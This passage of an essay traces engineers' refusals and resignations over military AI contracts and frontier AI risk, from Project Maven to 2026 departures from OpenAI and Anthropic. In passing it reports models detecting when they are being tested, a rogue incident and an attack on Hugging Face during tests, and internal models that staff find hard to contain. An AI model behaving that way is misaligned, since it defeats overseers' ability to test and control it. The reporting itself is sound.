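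Laura Nolan, who led an engineering team in Dublin, had learned of the same work in late 2017, when a colleague told her that her team would have to help build isolated data centres. She asked why anyone wanted something so expensive, and he told her about Maven. In an interview with Mozilla (2022), she describes a planned system that would track everyone in an area and let an analyst click on a house to see who had visited. She complained to nearly every senior person she could reach, and resigned after Google published its AI principles in June 2018. The principles ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but Nolan thought no such norms existed, so the rule would allow almost anything. She relied on what a colleague told her and on Google's own documents, and did not need a panel to interpret them.

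Other employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract. One of the organisers, under the pseudonym Kim, told Ben Tarnoff that the letter got a hundred signatures on its first night and a thousand within the next day. Eventually more than 4,600 people signed, at least 13 resigned, and over 700 joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). One person who resigned told Gizmodo (2018) that they tried to remember that "Google's decisions are not my decisions", but still felt a responsibility to speak up. Few of the signatories can have worked on Maven, so many seem to have felt implicated in what their company did.

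### What the academics added

In May 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons, published academics' *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The letter asked Google to end the contract, promise not to develop military technology and support a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that through Maven, Google "becomes implicated in the questionable practice of targeted killings", and expressed particular concern about strikes on people whose patterns of behaviour looked suspicious.

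This was close to an outside verdict as defined here, because independent scholars condemned a named project and gave their reasons. But they relied on press reports rather than Google's own documents. They also addressed the company's executives and did not ask its staff to refuse any work.

The academics' letter came after Google staff had acted. It opens by supporting the "3100+" employees who had already objected, and it appeared on the day Gizmodo reported the resignations. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* quotes Gizmodo's report as saying that more than 90 academics had released the letter "today", and Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, summarised that report on 14 May. Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, dates the letter to 17 May,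 but that must be too late, because The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) counted nearly 300 signatures on 15 May. The letter had 1,179 signatures by 25 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Google signs the contract, and some staff object |
| Early 2018 | Engineers refuse to build the air gap |
| February–April 2018 | News spreads inside Google, and thousands sign the petition |
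| 14 May 2018 | The press reports about a dozen resignations, and the academics publish their letter |
| 1 June 2018 | Greene tells staff that Google will not renew the contract |

The academics therefore cannot have caused the engineers' refusal, most of the petition's signatures or the first dozen resignations, but they may have influenced Google's decision. Kim said their letter had "a massive effect" because it gave the staff credibility and put pressure on Fei-Fei Li, a senior Google AI scientist who was also a Stanford professor. One signatory, Terry Winograd, had supervised the doctoral work of Google's co-founder Larry Page. However, Kim had reason to speak well of allies and could not see what persuaded the executives. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion by its staff.

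Journalists may have mattered more than academics. On 12 April the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the military, which managers had denied. Kim compared the effect inside Google to a bombshell. Many staff already thought the company should stay out of war, but they had lacked an accurate account of what it was doing.

Liz O'Sullivan got such an account from Matt Zeiler, her chief executive at Clarifai, a much smaller company with a Maven contract. In January 2019 she wrote to him and the whole staff to ask whether their image recognition software would end up in weapons. KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* reports that Zeiler told a staff meeting a week later that it probably would, including autonomous weapons. She resigned the next day. Experts could have told her that this was likely, but Zeiler's admission was better evidence.

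### Amazon's facial recognition

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, revealed that Amazon was selling its face-matching service, Rekognition, to police. In June employees wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop the sales, and one of them later said that more than 450 people had signed. In July the ACLU tested Rekognition by comparing photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. The service wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default setting, which was too lenient for police work.

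The researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a more systematic audit in January 2019. They found that Amazon's software misclassified the sex of about 31% of darker-skinned women in photographs, but made no such errors for lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name. That April, more than two dozen AI researchers, including Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist in Amazon's cloud division, defended the audit in an open letter. They called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, but Amazon kept selling it.

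On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. IBM said on 8 June that it was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition software to police until a federal law regulated it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

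The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. Amazon had resisted the audit for more than sixteen months but acted within sixteen days of Floyd's death, and three competitors are unlikely to have changed course in the same week without a shared reason. When Amazon announced the suspension, it mentioned giving Congress time to pass rules but did not mention the audits. Buolamwini and a colleague had found errors in IBM's and Microsoft's software a year before the Amazon audit, but both companies had since greatly reduced them, so inaccuracy alone does not explain why they withdrew.

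But the audits probably help explain why the protests affected this product. Facial recognition had played no part in Floyd's death, but by 2020 many journalists, politicians and employees associated it with racial bias, largely because of these studies. The experts' work had little effect on police sales when it appeared, but executives could draw on it when they wanted to respond to public anger. There is no well-known case of Amazon engineers refusing to work on Rekognition, so the work did not have its effect by persuading engineers to stop.

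An audit can also miss what people think is unjust. Amazon could have answered Raji and Buolamwini's criticism by making its software equally accurate for everyone, but someone who objects to police tracking crowds might think a more accurate system is worse.

Yves Moreau, an engineering professor in Belgium, has made the broader objection to research that helps governments identify persecuted groups such as the Uyghurs in China. He asks journals to investigate particular papers and retract them. According to Mozilla's *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), he had challenged about 60 papers and obtained eight retractions. Moreau says that scientists have a great deal of moral authority, "which we almost never use". Editors can act on his judgments without giving up their jobs, but most of the papers had not been retracted.

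### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

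On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They said they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. More than 200 people had signed by that evening, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google.

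The signatories had identified the same problem as in the example of the hundred engineers, and they addressed it by counting colleagues instead of asking for an expert verdict. But they asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms without committing to stop work if the leaders accepted them. An engineer reading the list could learn how many colleagues objected, but not how many would walk out with her. Only about 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had signed, compared with roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff in 2018. But most Alphabet employees don't work on AI, so support among those who do was probably higher.

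OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day. At least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

At Google, more than 100 AI staff asked the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to support the same limits as Anthropic, according to The Decoder. In April, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Pichai to refuse all secret military work. They argued that Google could not monitor its AI on air-gapped networks, The Next Web reports. The Group of Nine had refused to help build that kind of system. Google signed a deal anyway. Under the agreement, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly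 supervise, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording was not binding.

Google's staff had less leverage than in 2018. Several competitors had already accepted similar terms, and layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs. Laura Nolan says that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find out what others thought. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter to management.

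### The experts who were asked to help

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and resigned after Google signed it. By Turner's account, most of the prominent people he asked did not help.

On 25 February Turner was at a conference in Paris held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and asked Bengio for a public statement supporting Anthropic and opposing unregulated autonomous weapons. Bengio's office replied that he would not make one and gave no reason. Turner also approached Stuart Russell, the association's founder, who has campaigned against such weapons for more than a decade. Russell agreed to try, and called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" on stage. The association's interim director promised to poll members on whether to issue a statement, but no poll or statement followed. Turner says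 the director's reasons included a lack of time and Anthropic's earlier announcement that it would not back down.

Inside Google, Turner concentrated on Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean and other AI researchers from rival companies signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In March the New York Times reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' fears that the company might back out of military work again. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred it to his policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment.

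Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. This is a guess based mainly on the contract's lack of binding limits, and Dean may have argued against the deal in private. Dean left Google in August without publicly linking his departure to the deal. Russell and Bengio may also have had good reasons that Turner never heard. Turner reports that Hassabis told staff the company's principles had not changed and that it needed to work with democratic governments.

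If Turner's account is broadly right, the process leading from expert verdict to refusal failed at the first step, getting a verdict. Bengio had signed the academics' letter about Maven in 2018, and he and Russell had both backed a call for international limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in September 2025. But experts who endorse a general principle may be much less willing to apply it to a particular contract within two days, especially if that means confronting a government. McMahan's court would have had a duty to rule and staff already following events, whereas in 2026 a verdict depended on whether a few busy people chose to speak.

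The pledge Dean signed has a related weakness, because nobody had the job of deciding what it required and each signatory could choose the more convenient reading. Turner thinks it obliged signatories to leave once Google had sold its models without binding limits, but a signatory could answer that supplying a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting a weapon.

An expert statement might not have led many people to refuse. Turner resigned without one, and knew of only one other person, a director in Android security, who had left over the deal.

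### The case for leaving defence to elected governments

One argument against such refusals is that, in a democracy, elected leaders should decide how the country defends itself, within laws passed by the legislature. They have secret intelligence about its enemies, and voters can remove them if they buy the wrong weapons. Voters have no such power over engineers who refuse to build the right ones. Engineers who disagree with a policy can campaign and vote like everyone else. If the few people able to build a vital technology can block its use, they have a veto over national policy that nobody gave them. They might later use it to stop something today's protesters support, such as sending weapons to a country that has been invaded. Some of them would not be citizens. Kim called Google's international workforce "absolutely critical" to the Maven campaign, which a defender of this view could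 count against the campaign.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a version of this argument in February 2019, when employees objected to supplying the army with augmented-reality headsets. He said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. A few months earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that employees uneasy about military work could ask to move to other projects.

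A government's right to buy a headset does not oblige any particular engineer to build it, and an engineer who accepts Smith's offer of other work leaves the decision with the government. The Maven campaigners went further, trying to end Google's contract altogether. They can reply that Google was a private company deciding whether to bid, and that the Pentagon remained free to hire someone else, as it did. That defence is reasonable while other suppliers exist. Refusal would be most effective if staff at every capable company refused together, but the defence would then be much weaker.

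The argument also assumes that elected representatives have made the decision. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that several American laws seem to forbid mass surveillance of citizens, but agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it. Congress did not clearly choose this result, so a contract for "any lawful purpose" may permit uses that voters have never had a chance to consider. Congress is the right body to close the gap, but until it does, an engineer still has to decide whether to help with such work.

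Outside experts have no more democratic authority than engineers. They can say how often a system misidentifies people, and they may know more than most voters about how drone strikes are carried out. Their views on whether a war justifies those strikes deserve consideration, but nobody is obliged to follow them.

A second argument against refusal is that it leaves the work to less scrupulous people. Zeiler told NPR that countries like China were already building autonomous weapons, and that better image recognition would protect American soldiers and reduce civilian casualties. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who signed the academics' letter, also accepted that computer vision could be more accurate than human analysts. If careful engineers leave and the software gets worse, the civilians they wanted to protect may suffer. The academics answered that accuracy cannot solve the problem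 when the military is choosing targets on weak grounds.

This second argument has some support, since the Pentagon turned to companies that asked for less after Anthropic refused. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against domestic mass surveillance, while Google's did not. But the argument also helped to produce this result, because each company that signed made it easier for the next to say that refusing would change nothing. "We Will Not Be Divided" called for the companies to refuse together, as the biologists did in 1974, so that none could use this excuse. However, the letter did not cover xAI, which also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

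### A right to refuse at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, some DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted the company to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. A company spokesperson replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* says management rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through ACAS, a public conciliation service.

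The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body for such disputes, to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Steinhorn expected about 1,200 employees to vote soon and confirmed that the organisers still wanted staff to be able to refuse work for ethical reasons.

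The ethics body could issue verdicts on particular projects, and the right to refuse would let engineers act on those verdicts without resigning. The right to refuse is easy to reconcile with the democratic argument, because Google could still sell to governments and give the work to someone else. The ethics body would have a harder task, because it would need to judge uses on classified networks that Google cannot see.

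The right might also be difficult to use. The NSPE's Engineer Z could move to a team that did no munitions work, but an engineer who improves Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, improves it for both hospitals and armies. To avoid contributing to its military use, she might have to stop working on the model.

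## Refusals over the danger of advanced AI

A right to switch projects is little help to an engineer who thinks the most capable AI models are too dangerous to build, because almost everyone at a frontier AI company contributes to those models. People who refuse for this reason usually resign.

### OpenAI in 2024

The first large group of resignations came at OpenAI. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In a May 2024 statement, quoted in *Sidebar* (2026), Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within a few months. The figure is Kokotajlo's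 own estimate, and some of those people may have left for better jobs.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them openly and report dangers without punishment, but did not ask anyone to stop work. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. As with Maven, the outside experts were supporting insiders who had already decided to speak out.

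William Saunders, one of the signatories, had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he traces his doubts to a discussion of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous abilities. The highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger all of humanity. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release systems at the top two levels unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders proposed further changes, felt that the people in power ignored him, and eventually resigned.

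### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

The resignations of 2026 began in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. A departing OpenAI researcher warned that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent (CNN, 2026).

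Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September was different because his job had been to make models more capable. He had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post announcing his decision. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. Coxon thought a private company should not be taking that gamble.

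He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that anyone under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He left because of that pressure and because models were becoming harder to monitor. They now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

Coxon was also one of eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom New York Magazine interviewed for an article published on 5 October. The Chinese commentary account 不懂经 (2026) summarises the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?"). According to this summary, Coxon made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some of the people involved no longer expected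 governments to regulate AI in time, and had even less hope for international cooperation. Coxon had always assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In the essay, Benton blames competition for pushing every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and suspects that Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Many of Benton's former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. Benton doubts that governments will restrain the companies while outsiders cannot see what the newest models do. Benton joined METR to help show that independent checks are possible.

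David Robinson left OpenAI at the beginning of October after three and a half years. 不懂经 reports that he had led work on the Preparedness Framework and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier releases. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but could not safely continue that way as its models grew more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. He criticized how the company worked more than anyone's motives, and described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices. He wanted AI companies to be as careful as nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security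 of its test systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

### What changed their minds

The magazine's other interviewees had various reasons. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left it too. According to 不懂经, he said that OpenAI talked up the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks but needed its rivals to be villains. He thought both companies used these stories to justify building more powerful models. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing.

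Two others mainly wanted to work independently. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage describes more than six years at the company, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He later founded AVERI, which audits AI companies, because he did not want them to assess themselves. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, was worried about AI's effect on jobs. At least one interviewee thought outsiders could study that question better.

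The table sorts the reasons given by the nine people who explained themselves most fully. "Inside knowledge" means something the person learned at work about the company's models, plans or safety procedures.

| Person | Company left | Inside knowledge | Lost trust in leaders | Colleagues' views | Outside expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | – | – |
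| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | – | Yes | – | – |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | – | – | – | – |
| Pamela Mishkin | OpenAI | – | – | – | – |
| Jeff Wu | Anthropic | – | Yes | – | – |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | – | – | Yes | In passing |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Yes | – | – | In passing |
| **Total** | | **4** | **5** | **2** | **0** |

None of the nine credited an outside judgment with changing their mind. Benton's essay links to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but METR published it on 26 August, about two days before Benton left. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to be careful enough, "but other people do". He meant people who run hazardous plants, and they had not judged OpenAI.

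Some of the sorting is debatable. Robinson, for example, could count as having lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, since they set the pace he objected to. However, 不懂经 draws a similar conclusion about the magazine's eight interviewees. They knew about the risks before they joined, some joined because of them, and what changed was their trust in the companies. Five of the eight are also in the table, so the two findings overlap a good deal.

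Nine people are too few to rule out a substantial role for outside experts. If an outside verdict had prompted 28% of all resignations over safety, a random sample of nine would still have about a 5% chance of including no such case (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). These nine are also not a random sample, since all of them spoke publicly. Former employees also have a reason to emphasise what only insiders know, because journalists want that from them.

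Outside experts may also have influenced some of these people much earlier, by persuading them to work on safety. No expert panel had condemned a specific project that any of them worked on, so the table cannot show how they would have responded to such a judgment.

### Bengio's letter to staff

Bengio's letter of 8 October 2026 comes closest to an outside verdict addressed to the people who build frontier AI. In a letter that Nichols reported a few days later, 400 scientists made their request to governments instead. Bengio wrote to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", so he could expect them to listen to him when they would not listen to most critics.

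The letter says little about why AI is dangerous, perhaps because the companies' leaders hardly dispute it. Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that Bengio thought were very similar to his own. He complains that they do not act accordingly. By his account, the companies have given safety research a lower priority and are pushing relentlessly towards AI that can improve itself. Safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

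Bengio then rejects the two usual reasons for racing: that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China does, and that each American company believes only it will use such AI morally. He gives almost no argument against either, beyond saying that no country or company is ready to build AI safely. He also expects government regulation to come too late, although the companies themselves are asking for it. That prediction is important to the letter because an engineer could reasonably leave the decision to regulators if they were about to step in.

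Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. This history helps explain why he doesn't want to wait for governments. It gives less support to his remedy, because an engineer who leaves one company doesn't take it out of the AI race, let alone its rivals.

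Bengio makes two different requests in the letter. Near the beginning, he says he is not judging those who stay, and asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to help with work that could lead to a catastrophe. By the end, he tells anyone who truly puts safety first to leave. A safety researcher could reflect honestly and still conclude that she does more good by staying, but the second request implies that she doesn't truly put safety first.

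Bengio seems to expect that many readers are fooling themselves, because he once did. He writes that he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he told himself any catastrophe was far off and other people would find a solution in time. This admission makes the letter more persuasive than an accusation would have been. Readers can also use it to test their own reasons for staying, by asking whether they would accept the same reasons from a stranger who worked at a tobacco company. But motivated reasoning among AI engineers would not show that they are wrong about the danger, since people sometimes want to believe things that are true. It can also affect critics such as Bengio, who has now staked his reputation on the danger being real.

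Bengio also has an organisation to staff, the nonprofit LawZero. It began in June 2025 with $30 million from backers including the Future of Life Institute and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. LawZero announced a team of more than 15 researchers, who are developing Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world instead of acting in it, which LawZero presents as a safer alternative to the agents that frontier companies build. Bengio writes that he has a plan to secure billions of dollars more. LawZero has no shareholders, so he does not stand to profit as a company founder would. But he needs to hire the same scarce people as the companies he criticises, and his approach will look better if theirs fails.

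Bengio became convinced that AI is dangerous after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and founded LawZero more than two years later. A wish to recruit therefore cannot explain his view of the danger, but it could have influenced his advice to leave. An engineer might give full weight to his view of the risk and treat the advice more cautiously.

Coxon, Benton and Robinson had all left before the letter appeared. No employee is widely known to have resigned because of it, or to have published a reply explaining why they were staying. Some may have resigned or replied privately, and two months is not long to arrange a new career.

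### The case for staying

Staff can sometimes change what a company does from inside. OpenAI adopted its promise about the most dangerous models after Saunders and his colleagues spoke up in an internal discussion, which they could not have joined as outsiders. But he adds that many or all of the people who argued for it have since left, so the company has lost the employees most likely to notice if it weakened the promise.

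Some AI company employees have voiced concerns publicly without resigning, so they could not be dismissed as disgruntled former employees. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly confirmed part of what Coxon had said after he resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more worried. A few hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had wondered publicly whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

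In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. The executives' signatures made it safer for junior staff to sign, but also suggest that the request did not threaten the companies' immediate plans. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the statement but points out that the signatories ask for preparations and do not call for a slower pace now.

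Companies can also overrule their staff. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's military contracts, Altman told them that they might have opinions about particular American strikes, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". An objection to an unsafe model might get further than one about military policy. Still, an employee who stays in order to have influence should be able to name something she has changed.

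Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and frontier companies have the best ones. Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect infrastructure and defend against rogue agents, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If he is right, somebody has to build those systems, and it would be better if careful people did.

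Benton's move to METR is a partial answer, since evaluators can get some access without working for a developer. But while an outside team can find a flaw in a model's training, usually only the company's own staff can fix it. Access can also feel more useful than it is. 不懂经 reports Coxon's view that staying at a lab is one way of coping with powerlessness, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model being trained.

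**A worse replacement.** *George the chemist's* dilemma reappears in a debate on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The post *Do you work at an AI lab?* begged employees to quit and told each reader that if they did, the catastrophe would not happen. One commenter put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 50% but disagreed with the advice, arguing that whoever replaced the reader would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable and would care much less about the danger. The commenter thought it better to stay until many employees could demand a pause together.

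The post's author replied that the time for a pause was now, and suggested a strike to make companies move people from capability research to alignment. The commenter expected strikers to lose their jobs, but thought a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The author thought a company wouldn't risk the bad publicity of firing a group of expensive researchers, and recommended a union. The commenter liked the idea but worried that a union might put pay ahead of human survival.

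A hundred employees who stop work together have far more leverage than one who resigns, so an employee may have good reason to wait for others to join her. But if she plans to act later, she needs a way to tell when, and her work makes the models more capable in the meantime. "Pacing the Frontier" gathered enough signatures for a very disruptive strike, but the signatories asked for further preparations instead. The argument that an employee who leaves will be replaced is also weaker if her skills are rare, because her employer may not quickly find anyone almost as good.

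Many people at Anthropic believe that if the company slowed down, a more reckless one would take the lead. Saunders offers a definition of racing that can be used to examine this belief. He says a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it improves the company's chance of winning, and the company thinks its own victory would be better for the world than a rival's.

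The argument can be sound, but it depends on how much better that victory would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if a careful company leads and a 15% chance if a careless one does. By racing, the careful company raises its chance of leading by 5 percentage points. That reduces the overall risk by

0.05 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point.

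If the race also leaves everyone less time for safety research, and so adds one percentage point to the risk whoever wins, the careful company makes the world more dangerous by racing. If the careless company's risk were 60% instead, the benefit would be 2.5 percentage points and racing would be worth it. Saunders thinks some Western companies would be more responsible than others but is unsure by how much. He fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but he is more afraid of both sides cutting corners.

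He therefore wants anyone in a race to keep checking how close it is, to seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, and to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. For a company, stopping could mean making existing models more reliable instead of building smarter ones. He also sets a high standard of evidence for imposing a serious risk on other people. Expected benefits of only 1.1 times the expected harms would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong. A ratio of ten might be enough if people with no stake in the result had reviewed the case.

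Saunders intends these principles to work even for someone whose judgment has been distorted by the people around them. He lists warning signs that a person can no longer live up to the principles, such as managers withholding information from them or shutting them out of decisions, or bad decisions going uncorrected. He thinks the safest default then is to leave.

An engineer could make the same kind of written commitment for herself. Milgram's volunteers found it hard to stop partly because each shock was only slightly stronger than the last. An engineer who decided beforehand what would make her leave could compare her current situation with a fixed standard. An outside verdict could be one of her conditions. For example, she might decide to resign if an independent reviewer found that her company had broken its own safety rules and the company carried on regardless. She would then have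 decided how much the verdict mattered to her before a deadline or bonus could influence her.

### Staff who have already heard the warnings

Bengio and others have been warning about advanced AI since at least 2023, so most people who joined a frontier company after that knew what the critics thought. Researchers who found the warnings convincing often did not apply. Those who joined had either rejected the warnings or decided the danger was a reason to take part. A new warning with the same content therefore mostly reaches people who joined despite the earlier ones.

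A public warning from Yoshua Bengio should not change engineers' estimates of the risk much, because he warns about AI regularly. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her company's next model poses an unacceptable risk. She believes Bengio would be 95% likely to publish a warning this year if it did and 90% likely if it didn't. His warning would multiply her odds by only 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, raising her estimate to about 10.5%. Now suppose a well-known sceptic with the same evidence would be 30% likely to issue a warning if the risk was unacceptable and 3% likely if it wasn't. That warning would multiply her odds by ten and raise her estimate to about 53%. Bengio may be the better judge of AI risk, but his warning would tell her less because she expected it whether or not the risk was unacceptable.

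A verdict could be more informative if it addressed a question staff had not already considered. Most of the people in the table who lost trust in their leaders had already accepted that AI might be dangerous but believed their company would handle the danger well. They left when they stopped believing that. An outside body trying to reach such people would do better to investigate whether a company was keeping its promises than to argue again that superintelligence could kill everyone. According to The Straits Times (2026), Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. An engineer who joined because of that pledge might care a great deal whether independent experts thought its replacement was adequate.

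Resignations make the selection stronger over time. The people who leave over safety needed the least persuading, so the colleagues who remain are on average harder to convince. Those who leave would also have been the most likely to refuse first next time. If they leave publicly, their example may make up for some of this.

However, people who have discounted a warning can change their minds. Coxon told New York Magazine that his work had at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he had left the philosophical questions to other people. By the time he resigned, he was frightened of the models his team was about to train, or at least of the ones after those. He had known about the general danger for years, but it became real to him when he saw what the next models would probably be able to do. A panel with access to a company's plans could give other employees some of that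 information.

### Too dangerous to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

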